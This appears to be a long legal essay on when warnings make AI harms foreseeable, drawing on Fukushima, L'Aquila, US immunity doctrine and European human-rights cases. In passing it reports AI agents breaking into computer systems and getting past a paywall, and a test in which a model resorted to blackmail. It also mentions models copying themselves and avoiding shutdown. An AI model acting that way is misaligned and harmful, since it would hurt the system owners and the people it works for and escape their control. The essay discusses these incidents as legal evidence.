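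Before a judge considers any of this, the groups must show that they have the right to sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. Public Citizen and the others may be able to show that they diverted staff time in this way, but a person's fear of AI would not be enough on its own.

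The companies will probably also argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to build frontier models. A judge may hesitate to use a general law on business practices to shut down an industry that the legislature has just chosen to regulate. An order covering five companies would also leave their competitors, including those in China, free to continue.

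The plaintiffs' argument is stronger when it relies on events that have already happened. Besides the July intrusion into Hugging Face, they cite an attempt by AI agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents make further intrusions easy to foresee, but they would better justify an order to keep agents away from other people's computers than an order to stop developing advanced models.

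Public officials are asking for somewhat narrower orders. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, a condition that no developer can currently prove it has met.

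OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported that the pause had ended on 1 October. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which gives the plaintiffs one reason to want a court order.

The Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a similar earlier suit by its author, a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state. ChatGPT is still available there. If the nonprofits also lose, that will not show that a later catastrophe was unforeseeable, because a judge could refuse the injunction simply for lack of standing. The five companies will still have received a detailed written list of the dangers, which the next plaintiff can attach to a complaint.

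## How specific and how credible a warning must be

No court has decided how specific and credible a warning about AI must be before a developer has to act on it. Japanese courts have faced the same question about a tsunami warning. In 2002 a government committee published an earthquake forecast that implied a tsunami danger to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. Judges in suits by evacuees, a suit by shareholders and a criminal trial have since disagreed about what anyone had to do in response to the forecast.

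### The forecast of 2002

The committee belonged to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which the government set up after the 1995 Kobe earthquake because scientists' findings were not reaching the people who planned for disasters. The forecast covered the Japan Trench, off the Pacific coast, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the committee thought a magnitude 8 earthquake of a kind that causes unusually large tsunamis could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench. It put the probability of one within 30 years at about 20%.

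The committee had counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. It assumed that they occur at random but at a constant average rate, so the probability of at least one in 30 years is

1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 20%

For any particular section of the trench, such as the one off Fukushima, the estimate was about 6%.

None of the three earthquakes had happened off Fukushima. The committee included that section because the plates meet there much as they do further north. According to a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment, disaster planners in the Cabinet Office thought this was too weak a basis for expensive defences. They would have preferred the committee not to publish, but settled for a sentence in the preface about errors in the figures. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D. This forecast got an A for the size of the earthquake but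 a C, meaning "somewhat low", for both its location and its probability.

In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, to calculate how high the resulting tsunami would be. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator agreed that he should first ask the committee for its reasons. The regulator later let TEPCO deal with the forecast as part of a research project on probabilities.

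### What TEPCO calculated in 2008

TEPCO had the calculation done only after the regulator ordered a safety review of existing plants in 2006. An affiliated company took a model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it to the trench off Fukushima and varied the assumptions. In spring 2008 it reported that the sea could reach 15.707 metres at the southern end of the site. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. Their emergency power equipment was on ground floors and in basements, and TEPCO had not prepared for a tsunami that rose above 10 metres.

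In June TEPCO's engineers presented the 15.7-metre figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, and it astonished everyone at the meeting. A wall alone would have had to be about ten metres high to keep the water out. In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast before the company committed to any defences. TEPCO did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

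The real earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released more than twenty times the energy that the committee had assumed. The calculation had predicted water coming from the southeast, no more than about 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings. The water also came from the east and was up to 5.5 metres deep.

### Whether the state should have acted

Evacuees argued that the minister responsible for nuclear safety should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Four of their cases reached the Supreme Court together, and high courts had ruled against the state in three of them, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. The Sendai High Court, for instance, held that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site.

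In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected the claims by three votes to one, without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority reasoned that if the minister had given the order, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to stop the tsunami it had calculated, mainly on the southeastern side, and the real one would have flooded the site anyway. The minister's inaction had therefore not caused the disaster. Under *Hughes*, a defendant need not foresee the full extent of a harm, but the extent may still determine whether a reasonable precaution would have worked. Lower courts can now also leave foreseeability undecided. According to a summary published by Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024), the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable on the basis of the 2002 forecast, whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable.

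Justice Kusano, who agreed with the majority, also considered what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the committee forecast. He examined each reactor and concluded that the outside power supply would probably have survived, or that workers would have restored it in time. On this reasoning, the plant would not have needed a seawall against the predicted tsunami, and a seawall would not have helped against the real one. Kusano was "filled with horror" at how much this depended on luck. Unit 3, for example, was drawing its power through Unit 2 that day because of construction work.

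Justice Miura dissented. He thought the forecast was reliable enough because many experts had approved it after considering the objections, and because the safety rules covered even extremely rare tsunamis. Since a seawall takes years to build, he thought TEPCO should also have made the rooms with the emergency power equipment watertight. Some plants in Japan and abroad had already taken such measures. Miura believed TEPCO could have finished this work before 2011 and that it would probably have prevented the accident.

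The majority answered that hardly anyone before the accident had thought a seawall insufficient. Miura replied that TEPCO and the regulator had never seriously considered the problem, and that their neglect should not count in the state's favour. This is the better argument. If the accepted precautions are only those an industry has already discussed, an industry can limit its obligations by discussing very few. This is a particular danger with AI, where companies are still working out what the precautions are.

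### Whether the executives should have acted

In July 2022, less than a month after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court sided with TEPCO shareholders who had sued five former executives on the company's behalf. Its judgment, published by the Courts of Japan (2022), ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found "considerable scientific reliability" in the forecast because the country's top researchers had compiled it. The court held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. It found that the fifth executive had also failed in his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

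The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025. It accepted that the executives did not need to foresee a tsunami as large as the real one, only one that rose even slightly above the 10-metre ground. But it held that how convincing the forecast had to be depended on the precaution it would require. The court reasoned that a nuclear accident would be so terrible that anyone who took the forecast seriously would have had to shut the reactors down, rather than keep them running for years while TEPCO built defences. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant supplied about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area, and fuel for conventional power stations cost more than ten times as much. The forecast therefore had to be convincing enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the electricity supply, and the court held that it was not.

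Oddly, this reasoning requires a stronger forecast when the possible accident is worse, because only the most expensive response would then be adequate. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a larger possible loss makes a precaution easier to justify. The court seems to have been uneasy about its standard, because it added that nuclear executives should in future face a stricter one that requires less concrete foresight.

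In the criminal case, court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto, fellow executive Ichiro Takekuro and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata over injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 people after the evacuation. Newsday reports that the charge against Katsumata lapsed when he died. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. It accepted that the forecast did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than the site. The committee had given little positive evidence for the forecast, the Headquarters itself had graded its reliability as low, and other authorities had not fully adopted it.

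The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* points out that the burden of proof is lower in civil cases, but the shareholders still lost on foreseeability three months later. The institute says the two civil courts reached different conclusions because they disagreed about the forecast's reliability. That only partly explains it, since the High Court also thought nuclear operators should respect the forecast. The courts disagreed at least as much about what the forecast had to justify.

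| Ruling | Was the forecast credible enough? | Was the flooding foreseeable? | Was the accident avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, state liability (2022) | Not decided, but TEPCO's calculation was reasonable | Not decided | Probably not |
| Justice Miura's dissent (2022) | Yes | Yes, by about July 2003 | Yes, with watertight rooms |
| Tokyo District Court, shareholders (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by four of the five executives |
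| Supreme Court, criminal case (2025) | No | Not proved | Only a shutdown was at issue |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholders (2025) | Not enough to justify a shutdown | No | Only a shutdown was at issue |

Kusano also wrote a separate opinion in the criminal case, suggesting that the prosecution might have based its case on the wrong failure. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator promptly, but it waited more than two years and ten months. If TEPCO had reported it promptly, the regulator could have ordered it to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until the work was done, so all of them might have been off when the tsunami came. Kusano admitted that the regulator might not have given the order.

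His suggestion matters for AI because reporting takes little effort, so weaker evidence can justify it. A developer's worrying test result may not be enough to justify withholding a model, but it may well be enough to justify telling a regulator.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila

The charge in the L'Aquila case concerned reassurance, although people often remember it as Italy convicting scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. By early 2009, small tremors had shaken L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a major earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. On 31 March, members of Italy's Major Risks Commission met in the city to assess the situation.

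That day Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that without this reassurance, some of the victims would have followed the local custom of leaving the house after a tremor.

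In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

Giuliani's warning was more specific about time than the Japanese committee's, but it was not based on a sound method. De Bernardinis's guilt did not depend on whether he should have believed it. Nobody could have predicted when the earthquake would come, but an official needs a good reason to tell people they are safe, and De Bernardinis did not have one.

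AI developers also reassure people. A developer might publish a careful system card and then tell customers in a sales presentation that its agents always stay within their instructions. If a customer switched off its own monitoring as a result, the presentation could hurt the developer more in court than the system card. The cold-storage company could not use this argument because it never heard the presentation and so did not rely on it.

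### Four questions about a warning

These cases suggest asking whether a warning specifies the kind of harm, its source, its likelihood, and a precaution that would work. The Japanese committee was clear about the harm and its source and gave a probability, though a shaky one. It did not propose a precaution for the plant, and the seawall suggested by TEPCO's later calculation would have been too small.

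The Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk meets only the first requirement. It would be useless to the cold-storage company because it does not describe a warehouse break-in.

Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail is much more specific. Anthropic identified the harm, the model and the circumstances, and a customer could take the obvious precaution of requiring a person to approve the emails that the model sends. But the scenario was so contrived that the finding is weak evidence that the harm is likely.

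TEPCO's figure of 15.7 metres had the same weakness, because the engineers had chosen the conditions that would produce the highest water at the plant. The High Court counted this against the shareholders. A separate study for TEPCO in 2004 estimated the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year. When the same firm repeated the study with newer methods and expert opinions, the estimate rose to slightly less than 1 in 10,000, but TEPCO received that report only after the accident.

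OpenAI's account of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face best answers the four questions. It identifies the harm, the source and several precautions, but not how often such tests end in a break-in. Japanese judges doubted the tsunami forecast partly because no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima. A developer that runs similar AI tests after July 2026 can't claim that no break-in by an AI agent is on record.

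### When experts disagree

Japanese seismologists never agreed about the 2002 forecast. In 2004 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers asked six of them to divide their confidence between two theories. On average they gave 60% to the theory that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the theory that they happen only where they have happened before. Suppose the probability of one off Fukushima within 30 years was 6% under the first theory and zero under the second. The weighted average is then 60% × 6%, or 3.6%, so the experts' doubts lower the estimate by less than half. The risk to the plant was lower still, since not every such earthquake would have flooded it.

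The High Court instead read the survey as evidence that respectable scientists opposed the forecast. Their opposition is a fair reason to hesitate before closing two power stations, but a poor reason to leave emergency generators in a basement that isn't watertight, because a 3.6% chance of a nuclear disaster is still a very large expected loss.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that published probabilities of human extinction through AI are only guesses, and that averaging many guesses does not make them evidence. A probability can be based on past cases, as in car insurance, or on a well-tested theory, as with asteroid orbits. Human extinction through AI has no past cases, and no accepted theory predicts it.

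In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which gives people time to adapt. They expect companies to control AI systems with familiar methods such as auditing and monitoring. They think a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with dangerous ones. They also warn that drastic precautions could do harm. For instance, restricting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

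A developer accused of ignoring predictions of extinction could cite the High Court's ruling. The court was not convinced by a tsunami forecast based on three recorded earthquakes, and predictions of extinction are based on no comparable past events. If the only precaution available is to stop developing advanced AI, judges who followed the High Court would demand very solid evidence.

A short record, however, is weak evidence of safety. The Japanese committee's data went back only about 400 years, which is not long for earthquakes, and AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not deny that AI causes accidents or that criminals misuse it, and they expect dangerous systems to fail in small ways first. If they are right, early incidents, like those that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, are the warnings a careful developer should look for.

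Expert disagreement about where or how often a known kind of accident will happen lowers its estimated probability, but a cheap precaution may still be worth taking. AI break-ins are now in this category. If experts instead disagree about whether a harm could happen at all and the proposed precaution is drastic, as is still the case for human extinction, a court may reasonably find that the harm was not foreseeable.

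In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, had a group of people worried about AI debate a group of sceptics for several weeks. Afterwards, the typical worried participant still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. But the two groups identified events that would bring their views somewhat closer together. One was an independent evaluator finding, by 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For more ordinary harms, the most useful evidence would be the number of incidents alongside the number of tasks AI agents had carried out, so that outsiders could calculate a rate.

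In a lawsuit, the best evidence may be what the developer's own staff believed. TEPCO's engineers had recommended defences based on the 2002 forecast, but the High Court found that they mainly wanted to pass the regulator's safety review and that none of them had felt the danger was urgent. Messages saying they feared the next tsunami might have changed the result for the executives.

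## Whether governments can be held legally to warnings they received

People who sue a government over a danger it knew about often lose before the court considers what officials knew. Congress has kept the United States immune from lawsuits over policy choices, and English judges rarely find that a public body had a duty to protect people from harm caused by someone else. Official knowledge matters much more in European human rights law, under which several states have been held responsible for ignoring expert reports.

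### Policy choices and immunity in the United States

Before 1946, the victims of a careless federal employee generally could not sue the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act now lets them sue, with 13 exceptions. The main one, the discretionary function exception, bars claims about how an official used discretion or failed to use it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused" (statute quoted in Kreindler's *Discretionary Function Exception*). The government can therefore be immune even if an official knew of a danger and made an unreasonable decision about it.

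The current test for immunity comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, had caught severe polio after taking an oral vaccine, and his family sued over the government's decisions to license and release it. A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy specified what to do, the official had none, and the government is not immune. If the official did have a choice, the government is immune only if that choice was the kind that involves social, economic or political policy.

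Berkovitz's family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the manufacturer's safety data. Advocate Magazine's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception* explains that the exception did not bar the claim because a statute required officials to get the data.

A year before *Berkovitz*, Cass (1987) found the Supreme Court's existing tests so vague that their application was "far from certain". The answer to the second question in *Berkovitz* is still hard to predict, but *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made it easier for the government to win. Federal regulators had involved themselves in the daily running of a troubled Texas savings bank, and its former chairman, Thomas Gaubert, sued for $100 million. The Supreme Court rejected his argument that only high-level planning counted as policy, and held that routine decisions could qualify too.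 The official need not have thought about policy, as long as the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis". The government is not protected when an official drives carelessly on a work trip, because bad driving has nothing to do with policy.

After *Gaubert*, an official who never read a warning may have the same protection as one who studied it and decided that acting on it would cost too much.

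The exception also covers decisions about how closely to supervise an industry. In 1973 a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people. Plaintiffs complained that federal inspectors had approved the design without checking it properly. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the inspectors' agency was entitled to rely on manufacturers and make spot checks. Federal officials who leave safety testing to AI companies and their hired auditors would have a similar defence.

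### The Katrina canal litigation

Some people who sued after Hurricane Katrina had better evidence of official knowledge than most plaintiffs have. Their claims concerned the Mississippi River Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel that the Army Corps of Engineers finished in the 1960s. According to Legal Newsline's *Fifth Circuit reverses self in Katrina case against army engineers*, they alleged that the Corps had delayed armouring the banks, so the wash from passing ships eroded them and widened the channel. They argued that the wider channel allowed Katrina to produce a storm surge strong enough to breach a levee.

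In November 2009, after a trial, Judge Stanwood Duval found that the Army Corps of Engineers had been negligent and awarded a few plaintiffs about $720,000. Three judges of the Fifth Circuit largely upheld his ruling in March 2012. They thought the Corps had delayed because it made a scientific mistake about the danger, not because it made a policy choice.

Six months later, in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2012), the same Fifth Circuit judges withdrew their opinion and ruled for the government. They reasoned that the Corps had understood the benefits of protecting the banks as early as 1967 but also had reason to consider alternatives, such as dredging and raising the levees. They concluded that policy could have influenced the decision to delay, whatever the Corps's actual reasons. According to Climate Case Chart's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Consolidated Litigation*, the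 judges still agreed with Duval that a 1928 flood-control statute did not protect the government from these claims. That no longer helped the plaintiffs, because the discretionary function exception "completely insulates the government from liability", as quoted in 600 Camp's *Government immune in Katrina litigation* (2012).

Evidence that the Corps' engineers had seen the value of a precaution 38 years before the disaster was of little use against the agency, although it would have badly damaged a private company's defense. It may even have helped the government by showing that officials had options to weigh.

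Verchick (2012), in *Fifth Circuit's Reversal on Katrina Litigation Leaves Flood Victims Gasping for Air*, points out that the case could have exposed the government to billions of dollars in damages. Dyess criticises the court for applying the exception so broadly when the Corps had admitted wrongdoing. Other flood victims sued over the method of dredging to get around the ruling, but they lost under the same exception in the Fifth Circuit's *Berthelot v. United States*. Another group argued that the government had in effect taken their property without paying for it. They won at first but lost on appeal in 2018, partly because a failure to act does not count as a taking.

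Government immunity is not automatic. In 2019 a federal judge in Michigan refused to dismiss claims that the Environmental Protection Agency had responded negligently to lead in Flint's water supply. But plaintiffs usually need to show that an official broke a specific rule, and no federal statute orders anyone to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. If Congress required an agency to test every frontier model before release, and the agency skipped a test, the victims could rely on *Berkovitz*. They would also have to show that state law would make a private person liable in similar circumstances, which is difficult because private people do not license AI models.

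This gives agencies an unfortunate reason to keep their own rules vague. Justice Robert Jackson made a broader complaint in a 1953 dissent, writing that the old doctrine that the king can do no wrong had survived in the form "The King can do only little wrongs." The Supreme Court had applied the exception to a fertiliser explosion that killed more than 500 people in Texas City.

### Public bodies and harm by others in England

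Public bodies in England have no general immunity for policy choices. They usually owe the same duties as private people, but private people rarely have a duty to protect a stranger from harm that someone else causes.

In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a driver pulled out of a junction in Norfolk and seriously injured a motorcyclist. A bank of earth on railway land had blocked her view. The county council knew of earlier accidents there and had decided to have the bank removed at its own expense. It wrote to British Rail, got no answer and did not follow up. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the council was not liable, because Parliament had given it a power but not a duty to improve the junction. If the council had owed a duty of care, its defence on breach would have been very weak, because it had foreseen the harm and chosen a cheap precaution but not carried it out.

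Even an urgent warning that names the victim may not make the police liable in negligence. In August 2009 Joanna Michael rang the emergency services to say that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. The call reached the wrong police force, which passed it on without mentioning that he had threatened to kill her. South Wales Police gave it a lower priority, and he killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held by five to two that the police had not owed her a duty of care in negligence.

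A public body may owe a duty if it created the danger, had control over the person who caused the harm, or took on responsibility for protecting the victim. A British minister who only read a system card would meet none of these conditions. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, might owe a duty if it assured a particular hospital that a model was safe and the hospital relied on that assurance.

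Parliament has also given some regulators extra protection from lawsuits. When the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, its depositors could not sue the Bank of England for careless supervision, because a statute required them to prove bad faith. So they instead accused its officials of misfeasance in public office, which means deliberately or recklessly abusing official power. BCCI's liquidators abandoned the case in 2005, after more than 250 days in court. A future AI regulator might well receive similar protection.

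### What European states knew or ought to have known

The Supreme Court allowed Michael's family to continue with a different claim, under the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and Article 2 requires them to take some steps to protect people's lives.

The leading case on expert warnings is *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004). Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported to a local court that methane produced by the tip could explode and that nobody had taken measures to prevent an explosion. The authorities disputed the report and argued over who was responsible. In April 1993 the methane exploded and rubbish buried the nearest houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

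The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Turkey had failed to protect the lives of people living near a rubbish tip. It found that officials at several levels "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to them, and could have installed a system to extract the tip's gas without excessive expense. Turkey argued that the people there had built their homes illegally, but officials had tolerated the slum for years and taxed its residents. The court also criticised the Turkish criminal proceedings, which ended in suspended fines of less than ten euros each for two mayors.

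The phrase "ought to have known" covers constructive knowledge, so a state cannot avoid liability by leaving a report unread. But the risk must be real and immediate, and must threaten particular people or an identifiable group. The authorities need only take reasonable measures within their powers, and courts may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), which introduced the test, police had received repeated complaints about a teacher's obsession with a pupil before he shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The court found no point at which the police should have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

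Applicants have done better where experts recommended a specific and affordable precaution. Before mudslides struck the Russian town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, a state research institute had repeatedly asked the authorities to repair a protective dam and set up observation posts. They did neither, although the observation posts would have cost little and given residents time to leave. In *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), the court found a violation of Article 2.

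*Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) extended this protection to a much larger group. For decades, criminals had dumped and burned waste across an area near Naples with almost three million inhabitants. The court held that Italy had known of the problem for many years and had responded too slowly. The residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused any individual's cancer, and scientific uncertainty about its exact effects did not excuse inaction. The ruling helps people who complain about a general danger from private companies. However, the dumping had already happened and investigators could inspect it, unlike most of the harms predicted from AI.

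### Scientific reports as state knowledge

Courts have also had to consider warnings addressed to every government, such as those from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so they cannot easily claim afterwards that they were not warned.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older people to dangerous heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on the IPCC's findings and held by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own target for 2020 and had not set a national limit on future emissions.

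The association only had to show that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that Swiss action would have prevented it. This test is much easier to meet than the one applied to the Fukushima evacuees, who lost because the seawall that officials might have ordered would probably have failed. The court still rejected the individual claims of four women who had joined the association's case, because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

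In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states have a legal duty to use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate. It treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and said that states may have to take greater care as scientific knowledge improves. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The opinion is not binding, and a state seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses.

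Governments have a similar connection to some AI warnings. They commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and many signed the Bletchley Declaration. As with climate change, most of the danger comes from companies that governments would have to regulate.

But governments do not approve the AI report line by line, and it describes important disagreements among experts, especially about loss of control. Climate scientists can also calculate roughly how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature, which allowed the court to compare Switzerland's conduct with a numerical standard that governments had largely accepted. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI, so a judge could find that a government had no plan at all but would struggle to find that its plan was 20% too weak.

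Another obstacle arises when the harm comes from another country. On the same day as the Swiss ruling, the European Court of Human Rights rejected six young Portuguese people's case against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the other countries had no jurisdiction over people in Portugal, and that the applicants should first have gone to the Portuguese courts. Someone in Lisbon who is harmed by a model from California could therefore complain about Portugal's failure to protect them, but not about American regulators, since the United States is not a party to the Convention.

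### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, may soon make some British officials criminally liable for ignoring dangers, and many more for lying about them. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool supporters died. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reported that the House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July and that the House of Lords was expected to follow within weeks.

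The bill still had not become law in late November, when UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) page listed a Lords version dated 21 October as the current text. ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of the next vote. The campaigners object that MPs and peers who are not ministers could still mislead the public without committing the bill's new offence.

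The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, as it left the Commons, would require public authorities and officials to help inquiries and inquests with candour. They would have to come forward without being asked if they thought they had relevant information, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). After an AI disaster, this could bring out warnings that ministers had received in private. A company that performs public functions would have the same duty, but only for those functions.

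A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, applies to office holders who breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury. Under UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, the prosecution would have to prove that

- the office itself gave the person that duty;
- the person knew of the duty or ought to have known of it;
- the person intentionally or recklessly caused the harm, or a significant risk of it;
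- the conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected.

The words "ought to know" apply only to the duty. Recklessness in English criminal law requires the defendant to have actually been aware of the risk, so a warning in a report the defendant had not read would not be enough. The list of office holders includes ministers, but the Ministry of Justice says the offence is meant for jobs such as policing and firefighting, where people depend on the office holder for protection. A judge would decide whether a minister responsible for AI had a comparable duty, and would probably expect a statute to set it out.

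The offence of misleading the public, with a maximum sentence of two years, would be easier to apply to ministers. It covers seriously improper conduct by an official who intends to mislead the public or is reckless about doing so. The dishonesty must be significant or repeated, concern an important public matter, and cause or potentially cause harm, which includes distress. The Ministry of Justice expects prosecutors to treat an unprepared remark in an interview differently from a formal statement.

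### Suing a government that endorsed the warnings

Suppose the British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, had also received the system card from the cold-storage case and done nothing. An AI agent then broke into a hospital's network, and patients died. Their families would probably lose a negligence claim for the same reason the injured motorcyclist in Norfolk did. They would have a better chance with a claim under Article 2, which they could bring in British courts through the Human Rights Act 1998.

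The families could first argue that Britain had failed to regulate a dangerous activity. Article 2 requires states to have suitable laws and administrative controls for such activities, even if no one has identified a particular person at risk. The Bletchley Declaration would be good evidence that ministers knew controls were necessary. The government would answer that it had chosen a different method, such as voluntary testing, and courts generally give states a wide choice of methods. The families' argument would be strongest if ministers had promised controls and then adopted none.

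Families could also argue that officials had failed to respond to a particular danger. The declaration would be too general to support this argument, but the system card might be enough if it described recent attacks on hospitals and the government had the power to restrict the model or tell hospitals to disconnect it. If the model's American developer was beyond the government's reach, a warning to hospitals might be the only reasonable measure. Families who won would usually receive modest compensation.

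The cold-storage company would have a weaker claim. Companies can rely on the Convention's right to property, and Öneryıldız won compensation for the loss of his home as well as for his relatives' deaths. But states have more discretion over how they protect property than over how they protect life, and a company can buy insurance or improve its own security.

In the United States, the government's endorsement of a warning would make almost no difference to a negligence claim against it. The Bletchley Declaration contained no specific instructions for federal employees, so officials could still choose how to act, and that choice is easy to connect with economic policy.

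A foreign government might also draw on the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters and more than 40 sailors died. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them because it watched the strait closely, and held that it should have warned the ships. If US officials learned that an American company's agents were breaking into another country's hospitals and kept quiet, that country could make a similar complaint. It might have nowhere to bring the complaint, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

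In Britain, the easiest case to prove might concern what a minister said after the deaths. If the bill passes in its present form, a minister who knew about the system card but formally stated that nobody had warned the government could face prosecution for that statement, even if ignoring the card was lawful.

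## Whether foresight can be judged fairly after the event

Judges, jurors and members of public inquiries nearly always know that a harm happened before they consider whether anyone should have seen it coming. This knowledge tends to make the harm seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Roe*, Lord Justice Denning tried to guard against it by refusing to judge a 1947 accident by what was known in 1954, but experiments suggest that this is hard.

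### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted by a medical journal in 2003, reports the classic experiments. In the first, students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the actual one.

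In a study by Fischhoff, students who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In all of them, people who thought an outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who did not know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. One sentence in the account mentioned that British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they largely failed.

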